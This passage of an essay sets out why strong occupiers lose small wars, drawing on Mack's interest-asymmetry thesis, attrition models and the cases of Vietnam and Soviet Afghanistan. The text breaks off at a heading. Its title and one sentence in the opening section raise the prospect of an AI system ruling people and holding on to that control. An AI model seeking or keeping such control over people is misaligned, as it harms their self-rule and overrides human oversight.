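# Asymmetric resolve: why powerful occupiers lose small wars, and whether an AI ruler could be outlasted

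## Why the side with more at stake can outlast the stronger side

An asymmetric conflict is a war in which only one side can threaten the other's survival. Usually a large state, the strong actor, sends an army abroad to take or hold a territory, and the people who live there, the weak actor, fight it. Industrial powers won most such wars quickly in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. After 1945 they lost several, in Indochina, Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden and Vietnam. In each of these wars, the weaker side lacked the means to defeat the stronger side outright, but the stronger side's government gave up while its army could still have fought on.

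A common explanation for why stronger sides lose small wars is a difference in resolve, or cost tolerance, which is how much loss a side will accept before it gives up its aim. If the war matters more to the people under occupation than to the occupier, they may accept greater losses for longer and win by outlasting the occupier. Whether that would work against every kind of ruler is an open question, and it could become a practical one for people living under an AI system whose interest in controlling them did not fade.

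The best-known version of the argument is conflict researcher Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), which starts with a puzzle about French Indochina. France ruled the region for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. In 1946 the Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, began a guerrilla war, and by 1954 France had lost the country despite having nearly 200,000 men there. The United States later sent 500,000 troops to Vietnam and also had to leave. France failed with about thirteen times the force that had once been enough, so a shortage of soldiers can't explain its defeat.

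The weaker side could outlast the stronger partly because it had changed how it fought. Colonial armies had won easily because their opponents met them in open battle, where modern weapons mattered most. Mack quotes the military writer E. L. Katzenbach, who wrote that native troops had seen fit to die "with glory, with honor, en masse, and in vain". The independence movements of the 1940s and 1950s mostly used guerrilla strategy instead. They avoided pitched battles, inflicted losses over time to break the opponent's will, and hid among friendly villagers, in crowded cities or in forests. This explains why the insurgents survived, but Mack thought it was harder to explain why the occupier went home, and spent most of the paper on that.

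### From costs abroad to quarrels at home

Insurgents cannot invade the metropole, the home country of the occupying power. Mack thought this was so obvious that people had ignored its implications. Even if the insurgents wiped out the entire army sent against them, nothing physical would stop the government from raising another. In 1954 the Vietminh destroyed a French force in a set-piece battle at Dien Bien Phu, and the shock ended France's war, yet only 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina had taken part. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, American troops there made up about a quarter of one per cent of the American population. Both countries had plenty more men, but they lacked the ability to get their own voters, politicians and soldiers to carry on, which Mack calls the political capability to wage war. An insurgent movement that can't destroy its enemy's military means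 can win only by destroying this political capability.

Mack argues that political capability runs out on one side before the other because of an interest asymmetry. The war is total for the people under occupation, since a foreign army is already in their country and defeat means living under it, but limited for the occupier, since nobody in Paris or Washington expects to lose their own country even if they lose the war. When a country's survival is in danger, the war comes first and few people argue about it. Britain, for example, suspended elections and formed a coalition government to fight Germany in the Second World War. Without that danger, ministries, parties and interest groups still want money and attention for other things, and they can reasonably ask why the war should have them.

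At first, the stronger side loses soldiers and equipment. If the war grows, its government may have to raise taxes, tolerate inflation or introduce a draft. People who would have accepted all this if their country's survival were at stake now see no reason for it, and conscripts see less reason to risk their lives. More people also listen to moral objections. The bombing of Dresden caused little outrage in wartime Britain, while the bombing of Vietnam caused a great deal in the United States. Mack attributes the difference largely to how much each public thought was at stake.

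The quarrels then become a problem in themselves, because a government that spends its days defending a war has less time and goodwill left for everything else it wanted to do. As Mack notes, "time is a resource in politics". As this goes on, the balance at home shifts towards those who want to leave. Mack thought that leaders concede because they can no longer sustain the war politically, not because they are converted to the other side's cause or because the whole country tires at an even rate.

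Occupation tends to unite the occupied by giving rival groups a common enemy, which is why so many of these movements called themselves national liberation fronts. Mack gives two exceptions. In Malaya, the insurgents were mostly Chinese and deeply divided from the Malays. In Nazi-occupied Europe, most people thought surrender was a better choice than resistance, at least until the war turned against Germany. So even people with a great deal at stake won't fight unless they believe that fighting could work.

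Mack concludes that insurgents must meet two conditions to win. They must visibly avoid defeat, and they must keep inflicting losses on the occupier. Provoking the occupier into sending more troops helps, because it faces a dilemma. Troops spread out to control territory are easy to attack in small groups, but concentrating them leaves most of the country unguarded. Sending more troops would solve this problem but increase opposition at home, while withdrawing some to calm that opposition would make the military problem worse.

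The most famous statement of the idea, which Mack quotes, comes from Kissinger (1969), *The Vietnam Negotiations*, published just before Henry Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser. It gives as a cardinal maxim that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win. Kissinger reasoned that the South Vietnamese government, to be effective, had to protect almost all of the population, probably well over 90 per cent. The guerrillas only had to stop the government from consolidating its hold, and an occasional assassination or raid could shake people's confidence for months. American commanders hoped to kill enough of the enemy to make the losses unacceptable to North Vietnam, but the level of loss that Americans would accept, fighting thousands of miles from home, turned out to be much lower.

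By itself, the maxim overstates guerrillas' success. A band that survives in the hills while doing the occupier almost no harm hasn't lost, but it isn't winning either, and a government can tolerate it for decades. Mack's second condition corrects this.

Mack also overreaches in concluding that internal dissent causes every forced withdrawal from an asymmetric conflict. He writes in the same paper that the critical factor in Indonesia was an American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands, and he admits that nothing general can be said about when such pressure from an ally will appear. The more defensible claim is that a limited war gives its opponents at home an opening that tends to widen as the war drags on.

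### Willingness to suffer as arithmetic

Mack credits Rosen (1972) with one of the main ideas. *War power and the willingness to suffer* treats a side's willingness to endure losses, along with its material power, as a factor in who wins. A very simple model shows how greater willingness can make up for less power.

Let v be the value a side puts on winning and c its losses in each year of war, measured in the same units. Suppose each side fights until its total losses equal v. It will last v/c years, so the side with the larger ratio wins. The numbers below are invented.

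| Side | Value of winning (v) | Cost per year (c) | Years it lasts (v/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The occupied | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| The occupier | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| The occupier, if it cuts its costs | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| The occupier, if it has more at stake | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| The occupied, under much harsher repression | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |

In the basic case (the first two rows), the occupier leaves after five years, having lost 100 while the occupied have lost 500. The occupied won despite losing five times as much because they valued the outcome ten times as much. Comparing casualties is therefore a poor guide to who is ahead. Kissinger likewise complained that American "kill-ratios" in Vietnam were irrelevant even when they were accurate.

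The lower rows show why we shouldn't read too much into the interest asymmetry. The occupier can outlast the occupied without caring as much as they do. If it cares a tenth as much, it can still outlast them if the war burdens it less than a tenth as much each year. It can reduce its own burden or increase theirs, though harsher methods may also increase its burden at home or unite people who had been staying out of the war. Guerrillas have some control over these burdens too. The North Vietnamese started a considerable majority of the engagements, so within limits they could regulate their own casualties and, to some extent, American ones.

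A biologist's study of real wars gives the v/c model modest support. Researchers who study fights between animals distinguish two ways in which the loser might decide to quit. It might compare its strength with its opponent's, or it might carry on until it reaches its own limit. *What Determines the Duration of War?* (Briffa, 2014) applied this distinction to 44 wars between pairs of states, fought between 1823 and 2003. If states were comparing strength, wars with stronger winners should have been shorter, because the loser would have seen sooner that it was beaten. But wars were longer when the winner was more powerful, and also when the loser was. Briffa takes this as a sign of attrition. The support is modest because these were wars between states, not occupations, and Briffa measured things like population and military personnel, which reflect a state's capacity to keep fighting much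 more than its desire to.

### Why a rational loser would leave at once

The model has a serious flaw because it counts money and lives already lost, which a rational government would ignore since it can't recover them. Such a government would consider only whether the chance of the other side giving up in the next month justifies another month of losses. It would have no special reason to quit when its total losses reach v.

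Game theorists model this problem as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer losses until one quits and forfeits the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to describe animal conflict. In his original version, both contestants value the prize equally and choose at random how long to hold out. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) recount his finding that the average losses from the contest equal the value of the prize.

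Unequal sides make things stranger. Suppose that each side knows the other's v and c. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes, works through this case. If both sides are to keep fighting, each must be exactly indifferent between quitting now and waiting a little longer, which requires

c = λv,

where λ is the rate per year at which the opponent gives up. The left side is the price of waiting and the right side is the expected gain from it. Put in the numbers from the basic case. The occupier is indifferent only if the occupied quit at a rate of 20/100, or 0.2 per year. The occupied are indifferent only if the occupier quits at a rate of 100/1,000, or 0.1 per year. The occupied therefore quit twice as fast and lose two times out of three, although in the simple model they won every time.

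The reversal happens because each side has to quit at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between staying and leaving, so that rate depends on the other side's stakes. Levin gets the same odds from a similar example, calls the result strange, and suggests that it may be more realistic for the side that values winning less to drop out immediately. Levin also rules out the pattern in the table. If everyone knows that the occupier will leave after five years, it will bear five years of losses and gain nothing, so it should leave on the first day or never go in.

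The war of attrition model also has trouble explaining long wars when each side knows how much it values the prize but can only estimate the other's value. Myatt (2005) studied this case in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*. The basic game has many possible outcomes, so Myatt narrowed them down by adding small complications, such as a very distant time limit or a tiny chance that a player cannot quit. The side that looks weaker beforehand then almost always gives up at the start, even if it secretly values the prize more. The exit is less sudden when the complications are larger, and real fighting returns when the two sides look about equally strong. Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain delay. The predicted early exit fits poorly with the wars that interested Mack, in which the sides looked very unequal but fought for years.

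So the explanation needs something more, most obviously disagreement about which side is more determined. If looking determined can decide the contest, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, and neither has much reason to believe the other. Governments can unintentionally make this worse, leaving each public sure that the enemy is about to give up. Myerson (2021), in *Game Theory and the First World War*, points out that when leaders are good at creating shared beliefs within their own societies, two nations at war can end up with beliefs that contradict each other.

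Conditions also change during a war. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a war in which the burden of fighting drifts unpredictably and both sides can see it change. Each side surrenders once conditions get bad enough for it. Until then, both fight on, presumably hoping conditions will improve. This seems familiar from politics, where an election or a scandal can change the burden of a war overnight.

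Hidden information is not strictly necessary for costly conflict. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) models such conflict between fully informed states. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, cite Mack and argue that standard models fit Vietnam and Algeria badly, because one side was fighting for its existence and the other would survive a defeat. They replace the simple waiting game with a tug of war, in which each battle moves the front one step towards one side's end of the line. Losing is worse than continued deadlock, and a distant loss weighs less than an immediate one, so a side that expects to lose can still prefer to hold on. The model also allows for a draw, in which neither side makes any further effort and the front stays where it is.

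Mack's own answer is politics, and it may be the best defence of the v/c model. The equations treat each side as a single person with one v and one c. But an occupying state contains some people who started the war and would be harmed by admitting failure, others who bear its costs, and many who hardly notice it until the draft or the tax bill reaches them. Sunk costs matter there because past deaths are part of what people argue about. Mack says the long-run outcome depends on what the war's opponents believe is at stake and how much political capital they can muster. The occupier's v is then best read as the total cost at which those opponents become strong enough to end the war. This reading is cruder than the game theory, but it doesn't require either side to leave on the first day.

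### Three predictions

Mack qualified the argument in three ways and called them hypotheses. Each can be stated as a change in v or c.

The first prediction is that closed regimes hold out longer on average, and that when they do give up, the pressure comes from insiders. Political vulnerability is the likelihood that the public or rival elites at home will force leaders to stop a war short of its aims. It should be lower where the government censors the news and jails protesters. A given number of dead soldiers then does the leaders less political harm, so c is smaller and the regime lasts longer. Mack heavily qualified this argument. Dictatorships also have to divide up resources, and the quarrel may move inside the ruling elite, as he thought it had in Portugal, where modernisers wanted closer ties with Western Europe and saw the African wars as an obstacle.

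Settlers raise v. They are people from the metropole who have made their lives in the territory, and they have a survival stake because losing would end their existence or way of life. Their presence should make the metropole less willing to withdraw. If it decides to leave anyway, Mack expected the settlers to try to break away and rule alone, as the white minority in Rhodesia had done. Both sides would then be fighting for survival, and the war would no longer be asymmetric in Mack's sense. Mack predicted that settlers on their own would in many ways be harder to beat than the far more powerful state behind them, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. This prediction is an unusually good test of the theory because the settlers are weaker than the metropole but have more at stake.

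An occupier's other strong interests also raise v, even when nobody threatens its survival. The more important they are, the more it should resist withdrawal. Mack's examples are the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Invaders from the west had attacked Russia twice that century, Czechoslovakia lay on the route, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that a successful revolt would spread to other satellites and eventually to the Soviet Union.

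We can't tell from these two cases which prediction is right. The Soviet Union was a closed regime, it had a strong security interest, and it crushed the resistance before attrition could start. Any one of these would explain the outcome. A case involving a closed regime with little at stake, or a democracy with a lot at stake, would be more informative.

Mack doubted that statistics could settle such questions, because there were too few asymmetric wars and "interest" was too vague to measure. Others have used statistics anyway, including Ivan Arreguín-Toft and Patricia Sullivan. Arreguín-Toft thinks how the two sides' strategies match up matters more than the stakes, while Sullivan explains outcomes by the kind of aim the stronger side pursues. Mack also expected Portugal to leave Africa and Britain to leave Northern Ireland.

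The bigger problem is probably that "interest" is vague. When an occupier stays, anyone can say afterwards that it must have had more at stake than one that left, so no case can count against the theory. To avoid this, one has to judge the stakes from things like settlers, borders, minerals and past invasions before looking at who stayed.

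## The United States in Vietnam, 1965 to 1975

The Vietnam War fits Mack's argument better than any other case. A 1954 settlement ended France's war and left a communist government in Hanoi ruling the north and an anti-communist one in Saigon ruling the south. Hanoi then directed an insurgency against Saigon, and the southern insurgents became known as the Viet Cong. By early 1965 South Vietnam was close to collapse. President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against the North in March and sent the first American combat troops within days.

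On paper, the United States was far stronger than North Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's total because great powers have commitments elsewhere. The United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million under arms, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam. The resulting ratio is 49 to 1, or 53 to 1 once each side's fighting allies are included. These figures measure potential power, and most American power stayed at home even at the peak of the ground war in 1968.

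### What Washington thought was at stake

Mack assumed that a distant war matters less to the stronger side, but few people in Washington talked that way in 1965. The reporter David Halberstam, later a famous critic of the war, wrote that year that Vietnam was perhaps one of only five or six countries truly vital to American interests. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited*, Johnson never suggested during the 1964 campaign that defeat would be acceptable. Arreguín-Toft argues against Mack that a state that sees itself as leader of the free world can treat the loss of a remote ally as a threat to its own position, especially if it believes that one loss will lead to another. On this view, American leaders kept the war limited because they feared a world war with China, not because they thought South Vietnam was unimportant.

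Johnson really did fear China. Lorell and Kelley (1985), in *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, interviewed thirteen officials of the period, who generally agreed that this fear was probably the most important restraint on him. Restraint alone doesn't prove that the stakes were low, because a government can want something badly and still refuse to risk nuclear war for it. But Johnson also held back to protect the Great Society, his programme of social reform, which was still before Congress. Kort (2017), in *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*, describes a president who put domestic affairs first and would commit only enough force to keep Saigon from losing. Governments that believe their country's survival is in danger don't usually limit a war to protect their domestic programme.

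The American stake also depended on the theory that a communist victory in South Vietnam would lead to others in Asia, and events soon weakened that theory. Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, points to a coup in late 1965 that pulled Indonesia away from its pro-communist leanings, and to China's turn inward during the Cultural Revolution. Both made a run of communist victories in the region less likely, so South Vietnam was losing its value to the United States just as the war was becoming expensive. Hanoi's stake was in who governed Vietnam, and it is hard to imagine events abroad changing that.

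American leaders sincerely thought they had a great deal at stake in 1965. Mack's argument still holds if "less at stake" means having an interest that a country can reconsider without endangering itself.

### The search for a breaking point

The United States wanted Hanoi to leave the South alone, and its officials expected that enough punishment would make it do so. They did not set out to overthrow Hanoi's government. *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) describes three ways they hoped the war would end. The insurgents might fade away, as others had in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. Hanoi might accept a negotiated return to the old border, as the communist side had in Korea. Or the Soviet Union might tire of the risk and press Hanoi to stop. At the end of 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty.

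Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign from March 1965 to November 1968, was the main way of applying this pressure to the North itself. According to Kort, it was meant to increase the harm the North suffered for supporting the insurgency until Hanoi agreed to negotiate, and to cut off the flow of men and supplies southwards until Saigon's side could win there. The bombing was supposed to escalate gradually, with pauses for Hanoi to reconsider. It achieved neither goal. McNamara's own reports indicated that the destroyed targets had no military value, according to Arreguín-Toft, and by 1967 he had concluded that pushing the North to its breaking point, if it had one, would amount to virtual genocide.

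Historians still argue about why the bombing failed. The orthodox view, as Kort summarises it, is that a farming country which got its weapons from China and the Soviet Union had little worth bombing, and that its leaders were too determined to be frightened. Revisionists reply that dependence on imports was a weakness, and that Johnson should have mined the port of Haiphong and attacked the railways in earnest. President Nixon did both in 1972, which partly tests their claim. American military experts judged at the time that trains from China could, after some adjustment, replace the lost sea imports. Mueller also reports that American aircraft finally destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in May 1972 after years of trying, but it was open again by July, and there was a bypass 200 yards away. This evidence counts against the revisionists, although by then the North had had seven years to learn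 to live under bombing.

The bombing and the ground war killed an enormous number of people. The official count of communist military deaths, 950,765 between 1965 and 1974, drew on the "body count", a system that rewarded officers for reporting high numbers. In a 1974 survey of American generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61 per cent said the count was often inflated. Mueller cut the figure to between 500,000 and 600,000. The lower end matches what the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap admitted to an interviewer in 1969, six years before the war ended.

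| Side | Military deaths, 1965–1974 | Share of pre-war population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46,498 | 0.02% |
| South Vietnam | 220,357 | 1.6% |
| Communist forces, Mueller's estimate | 500,000–600,000 | 2.5–3% |

To see how unusual this was, Mueller compared it with 100 international wars since 1816. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost even 2 per cent of their population in battle. Most of the exceptions came from the world wars, including France with 3.3 per cent in the first and Germany and the Soviet Union with about 4.4 per cent each in the second. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing 1.4 per cent. Mueller concluded that the Americans' mistake was reasonable, since they had good historical grounds to expect Hanoi to stop sooner. He also cites Rosen's finding, from 40 wars, that a side with more power but less tolerance for losses still wins about 60 per cent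 of the time.

The percentage depends on who counts as Hanoi's people. Mueller used 20 million: the 16 million in the North and about 4 million sympathisers in the South. Dividing by all 30 million Vietnamese would lower the losses to between 1.7 and 2 per cent, still very high but no longer comparable to those of the world wars. Either way, the communist side lost a share of its population roughly a hundred times as large as the American share and kept fighting. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, had said that the Americans would kill ten of his men for every one they lost, but "it is they who will tire first". The actual ratio was slightly worse for his side, counting those killed by Saigon's troops.

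This supports Mack less clearly than it first appears, because nobody was demanding Hanoi's surrender. Mueller stresses that Hanoi could have stopped at any time, kept the North, and perhaps tried again later. Japan had no such way out in 1945 and still gave up at a lower level of loss. In a comment published with the article, the political scientist Richard Betts replied that Hanoi saw the South as part of its own country, so unification may have been close to an absolute goal. Frederick Brown of the State Department went further and called unification central to North Vietnam's survival, because it defined the state's purpose.

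Both replies are plausible, but they come close to inferring the stakes from the suffering that the stakes are supposed to explain. Mueller does this too when he concedes that the losses Hanoi accepted suggest how much it cared. Evidence from inside North Vietnam would be better.

### Disputed and enforced resolve in Hanoi

American officials looked for divisions among North Vietnam's leaders throughout the war and never found any. Researchers who interviewed prisoners were astonished by their morale. Konrad Kellen, who did many of these studies for the RAND Corporation, found an almost uniform belief in the cause, a deep hatred of the United States and a conviction that defeat was impossible. Few North Vietnamese soldiers defected, and no unit surrendered. Many people concluded that all of North Vietnamese society was united.

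Vietnamese sources have since changed that view. The historian Lien-Hang Nguyen, who interviewed people in Vietnam and used records that outsiders had not seen, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Ho Chi Minh was by then a figurehead and that Le Duan, the Communist Party's first secretary, was in charge. In *Vietnam, 1967*, Nguyen (2017) describes how Le Duan and his ally Le Duc Tho built a powerful police state and pushed for full-scale war in the South, while Ho and Giap preferred to combine political and military efforts.

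*Domestic Politics in the Democratic Republic of Vietnam, 1963–1968* (Grossheim, 2024) recounts how Le Duan's faction won approval at a party meeting at the end of 1963 to escalate the war, hoping to take the South before the Americans could intervene. Giap and others favoured a slower guerrilla war because they feared that sending northern troops would bring the Americans in. In 1964 the party campaigned against "modern revisionism". It demoted doubters and sent them to the countryside, put everyone through re-education classes, and called students home from Eastern Europe to rid them of foreign ideas.

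Once the war began, the North Vietnamese government censored news of the huge number of deaths in the South and treated writing about the suffering as close to treason. An East German correspondent, whose country was on Hanoi's side, complained that the North Vietnamese were among the worst-informed people in the world. Casualties reached 222,000 between 1965 and 1967, and some of the officials who had lost the earlier argument began to say that the party had underestimated the Americans. They also told friendly embassies that Hanoi should adopt a more flexible foreign policy. In 1967, while Le Duan was planning a general offensive that Giap thought premature, the security services arrested suspected doubters or put them under house arrest. Many were close to Giap. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of July 27* notes that historians now see a serious rift in Hanoi, although American diplomats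 and journalists at the time thought decisions there were monolithic.

The new evidence shows that the extraordinary losses were partly one faction's choice. It doesn't show that Hanoi secretly cared little about unification, because the quarrel was mainly about how to win and how fast, and nobody in it seems to have proposed giving up the South for good. A different leadership with the same goal might have fought a slower war with fewer losses, or negotiated earlier.

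Mack's idea of political vulnerability also applies to the weaker side. As a resister, Hanoi had the advantage that Mack expected closed regimes to have as occupiers. Coercion can't fully explain the North's resolve, since frightened conscripts don't usually fight as its soldiers did, and the bombing seems to have rallied people who disliked communist rule. But nobody knows what losses the North Vietnamese would have accepted if they had been allowed to read the casualty lists and argue about them.

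### American losses and American opinion

Americans could do both. In the best-known study of what happened next, Mueller (1971), in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*, collected polls from the two wars that asked whether going in had been right or a mistake. Support began high in both and fell as casualties, meaning the wounded as well as the dead, accumulated. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Janda, in *Multiple Regression & Logarithmic Transformation*, reprints the equation that best fits the 22 Vietnam polls:

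support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(total American casualties).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold rise in casualties lowers support by the same amount, a little under 16 percentage points. The equation gives 74 per cent support at 1,000 casualties, 59 per cent at 10,000 and 43 per cent at 100,000. The 9,000 casualties after the first 1,000 therefore reduced support as much as the next 90,000. Mueller suggests that people with serious doubts stopped supporting the war early, and that the remaining supporters were much harder to dissuade. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the polls. The equation for Korea is nearly the same, with a drop of about 15 points for each tenfold rise.

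The close fit between rising casualties and falling support is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Mueller acknowledged, anything that rises steadily through a war will match a steady fall in support, including the passing of time. Comparing Korea and Vietnam gives better evidence. Casualties came fast in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, and the two declines in support look alike only when plotted against the logarithm of casualties. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Mueller later described a similar pattern in Iraq, where the American dead were volunteers and reservists. So the draft, which Mack counted among the causes of dissent, can't be essential to the decline.

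Support for the Korean War was about 15 points higher in surveys that asked about sending troops "to stop the Communist invasion". A tenfold rise in casualties lowered support by about the same amount. Gallup tried a similar phrase about Vietnam in 1967, and it made no difference. Mueller warns that the questions were not fully comparable, but the result is what one would expect if anti-communism had stopped persuading people that a distant war was necessary.

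George Ball, the under-secretary of state, warned in 1965 that public support for the war would fall, as it had during the Korean War. Lorell and Kelley found that his colleagues largely ignored him. These officials thought the public firmly supported the defence of South Vietnam and would continue to because the cause was important, and they never expected casualties to rise as high as they did.

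### The Tet offensive

On 30 January 1968, the lunar new year holiday of Tet, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam. Le Duan hoped to set off a popular uprising that would topple the government in Saigon. He may also have had American voters in mind, since 1968 was an election year and History Today's *The Tide Turns in Vietnam* credits him with a keen understanding of the American political calendar.

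The uprising never came. Nguyen and Asselin (2024), in *Hanoi's Politburo at War, 1969–1975*, put communist losses in 1968 at nearly 40,000 killed and tens of thousands wounded. They add that many southerners, appalled by the destruction, rallied to the Saigon government. The Viet Cong never fully recovered, and northern soldiers had to fill the gaps in its units.

In Washington the effect was almost the reverse. The army asked for about 200,000 more men. Mack notes that the government refused such a request for the first time, even though the military situation had worsened. Johnson announced that he would not run for another term. Troop levels did not increase after March, and the United States had stopped bombing the North by the end of the year.

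The polls give little support to the claim that Tet turned the American public against the war. Mueller found the decline in support "fairly impervious to particular events", and The Wilson Quarterly's *Public Opinion, Korea and Vietnam* reports that 36 per cent of Americans still approved of the war in May 1970. Influential people, however, did change their judgement in early 1968. By 1967 a growing number of civilian officials in the Defense Department saw casualties as a main reason for the loss of support. After Tet, according to Lorell and Kelley, many prominent figures became convinced that the public would not go on accepting the war's losses indefinitely. Officials had spent years promising progress, and an attack on this scale made another such promise hard to believe.

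This fits Mack's account well. Americans tired of the war unevenly, and a large minority never did. Opponents of the war slowly gained ground until a shock persuaded American leaders that they could no longer ask the country for more. But Hanoi had gambled on a quick victory rather than a patient guerrilla campaign. It lost the battle, then benefited from a political collapse in the United States that was at most its second aim.

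### Whether a better strategy would have won

Some writers think the United States failed because it fought badly, and that its will would have held if it had fought well. Arreguín-Toft, who makes the most systematic case, argues that strong powers lose when their strategy doesn't match their opponent's, because the mismatch prolongs the war. American forces won when they met regular units in open battle. They did badly when they hunted guerrillas with artillery and air strikes, which killed villagers and drove others towards the Viet Cong. Two other methods worked better. Small teams of marines lived alongside village militias and patrolled from the villages, and the Phoenix programme identified and killed Viet Cong leaders.

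American generals had doubts about the strategy before the war had properly begun. Kort reports that in January 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told McNamara that gradually increasing the pressure could not succeed. By that November most of them thought the United States should either do more or leave.

But the strategic explanation does not easily account for how the war ended. In Arreguín-Toft's judgement, American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. If so, they had found methods that worked well enough, and their government withdrew them anyway. He explains the withdrawal by saying that victory took too long for a public that had been promised a quick one, which relies on Mack's idea of political vulnerability. The two explanations are less opposed than they first appear, because bad strategy prolonged the war and Americans would not tolerate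 a long war that their country could survive losing.

It is also unclear whether there was a winning strategy that the United States would have been willing to carry out. In a history of the war that Mueller quotes, Betts and Leslie Gelb suggested, partly in irony, that some combination of nuclear weapons, a million men, unrestricted bombing, a near-perfect effort to win over the villages and deep reform in Saigon might have worked. Mueller thought that even invading the North might only have spread the guerrilla war across Indochina.

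### Withdrawal and the fall of Saigon

After 1968 both sides tried to limit their losses. Nixon began withdrawing troops in 1969 and handed the ground fighting to the South Vietnamese, whom he supplied generously. Hanoi adopted what it called an economy of forces, in which its regular units avoided large battles and went back to ambushes and small raids while they rebuilt. Nguyen and Asselin show that the American withdrawal both pleased and worried Hanoi. The less the Americans were involved, the harder it was to present the war as resistance to a foreign power, and South Vietnam's growing army was competing with the Viet Cong for recruits. Nixon was also courting China and the Soviet Union, which supplied Hanoi's weapons.

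In 1971 the United States gave Hanoi the concession that mattered most, agreeing that northern troops already in the South could stay there after a ceasefire in return for the release of American prisoners of war. By the spring of 1972 nearly all American ground troops had left, and Hanoi invaded the South with 14 divisions and 200 tanks. The South Vietnamese army and American air power stopped the attack, and somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 North Vietnamese died. After the United States bombed Hanoi heavily that Christmas, the parties signed an agreement in January 1973 and the remaining American troops left.

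According to Betts, each side lowered its demands under pressure, but Hanoi changed only its timetable, while Washington eventually gave up its aim because "the public preferred defeat to endless war". Nixon had secretly promised Saigon that he would retaliate if the North broke the peace agreement. Congress then banned American military operations in Indochina, and in 1974 it cut the aid that South Vietnam's army depended on for ammunition and spare parts. When the North attacked again in 1975, the South Vietnamese government ordered a large retreat that turned into a rout. Regular North Vietnamese divisions took Saigon in April.

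North Vietnam's regular army took Saigon in 1975, by which time guerrillas were a minor part of the war. Kissinger's maxim that the guerrilla wins by not losing describes only how the Americans came to leave. After that, the North's army defeated the South's with plenty of help from Moscow and Beijing. If Hanoi had had only guerrillas, the stalemate might have lasted for years after the Americans left.

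South Vietnam is also the hardest part of the war to fit into an argument about stakes. Its government was fighting for survival, because losing would abolish it. Official figures count 220,357 deaths among its soldiers, which is 1.6 per cent of the South's population, or 2.2 per cent excluding the 4 million people whom Mueller counted on the communist side. By this measure, Saigon's losses were in the same range as Hanoi's, which looked almost unprecedented. These high stakes did not prevent corrupt and divided leadership, or free South Vietnam from dependence on an ally that had less to lose.

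The war is good evidence that a much stronger power can be outlasted when it can go home and live with the result. It is much weaker evidence that the side with more at stake will win, since Hanoi could have stopped fighting and survived, while Saigon, which lost, could not. Attrition wore down the Americans' willingness to stay, but the Saigon government had nowhere to withdraw to, so Hanoi had to conquer it.

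## Two occupiers leave Afghanistan, in 1989 and in 2021

The Soviet Union and the United States each fought guerrillas in Afghanistan for years and withdrew without beating them. The two wars offer a rough test of Mack's prediction that closed regimes hold out longer, since both took place in the same country but the Soviet Union censored its newspapers while the United States held elections. The wars also differed in much else, including the decade, the guerrillas and the distance from home. The Soviet Union bordered Afghanistan, which by Mack's reasoning gave it more reason to stay.

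### What the Soviet war cost

A small and bitterly divided Afghan communist party seized power in a coup in April 1978, and much of the countryside rose against it. The new government kept asking Moscow for troops. Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet foreign minister, later recalled turning down 11 such requests, according to the University of Maryland's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987* (1987). In 1979 the Afghan prime minister, Hafizullah Amin, had the president murdered, and Soviet leaders began to fear that the Americans would move in. They overruled their generals and invaded that December. Soviet special forces killed Amin, and Moscow replaced him with Babrak Karmal. Soviet leaders expected little further fighting and an early return home, according to *H-Diplo Roundtable, Vol. XIII, No. 19* (Radchenko, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Artemy Kalinovsky's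 history of the withdrawal. Instead, their army spent nine years fighting the mujahideen, a loose collection of Islamic guerrilla groups.

The Soviet army was never big enough to control the country. According to the CIA's *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan* (1987), it had about 80,000 troops there in 1980 and about 120,000 in 1986. Fewer than half were available for attacks because the rest guarded bases and roads. The CIA estimated that the war had cost 15 billion roubles in seven years, a fifth of which Moscow would have spent on the same troops in peacetime. Annual spending had doubled since 1980 but was no more than about 2.5 per cent of the Soviet defence budget. The United States had spent four times as much per year in Southeast Asia, measured at American prices.

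The Soviet public knew very little of this. In May 1988 the Communist Party's leaders finally gave party members some figures in the *CC CPSU Letter on Afghanistan*: 13,310 dead, 35,478 wounded and a cost of 5 billion roubles a year. That cost is well above the CIA's figure, possibly because the CIA left out arms and aid that the Afghan government was paying for in natural gas. Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*, puts the final toll at almost 15,000 dead out of 620,000 who served. The deaths amounted to about 0.005 per cent of the Soviet population, roughly a fifth of the share that the United States lost in Vietnam. Far more Afghans died, with most estimates starting at around half a million.

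### How the Politburo decided to leave

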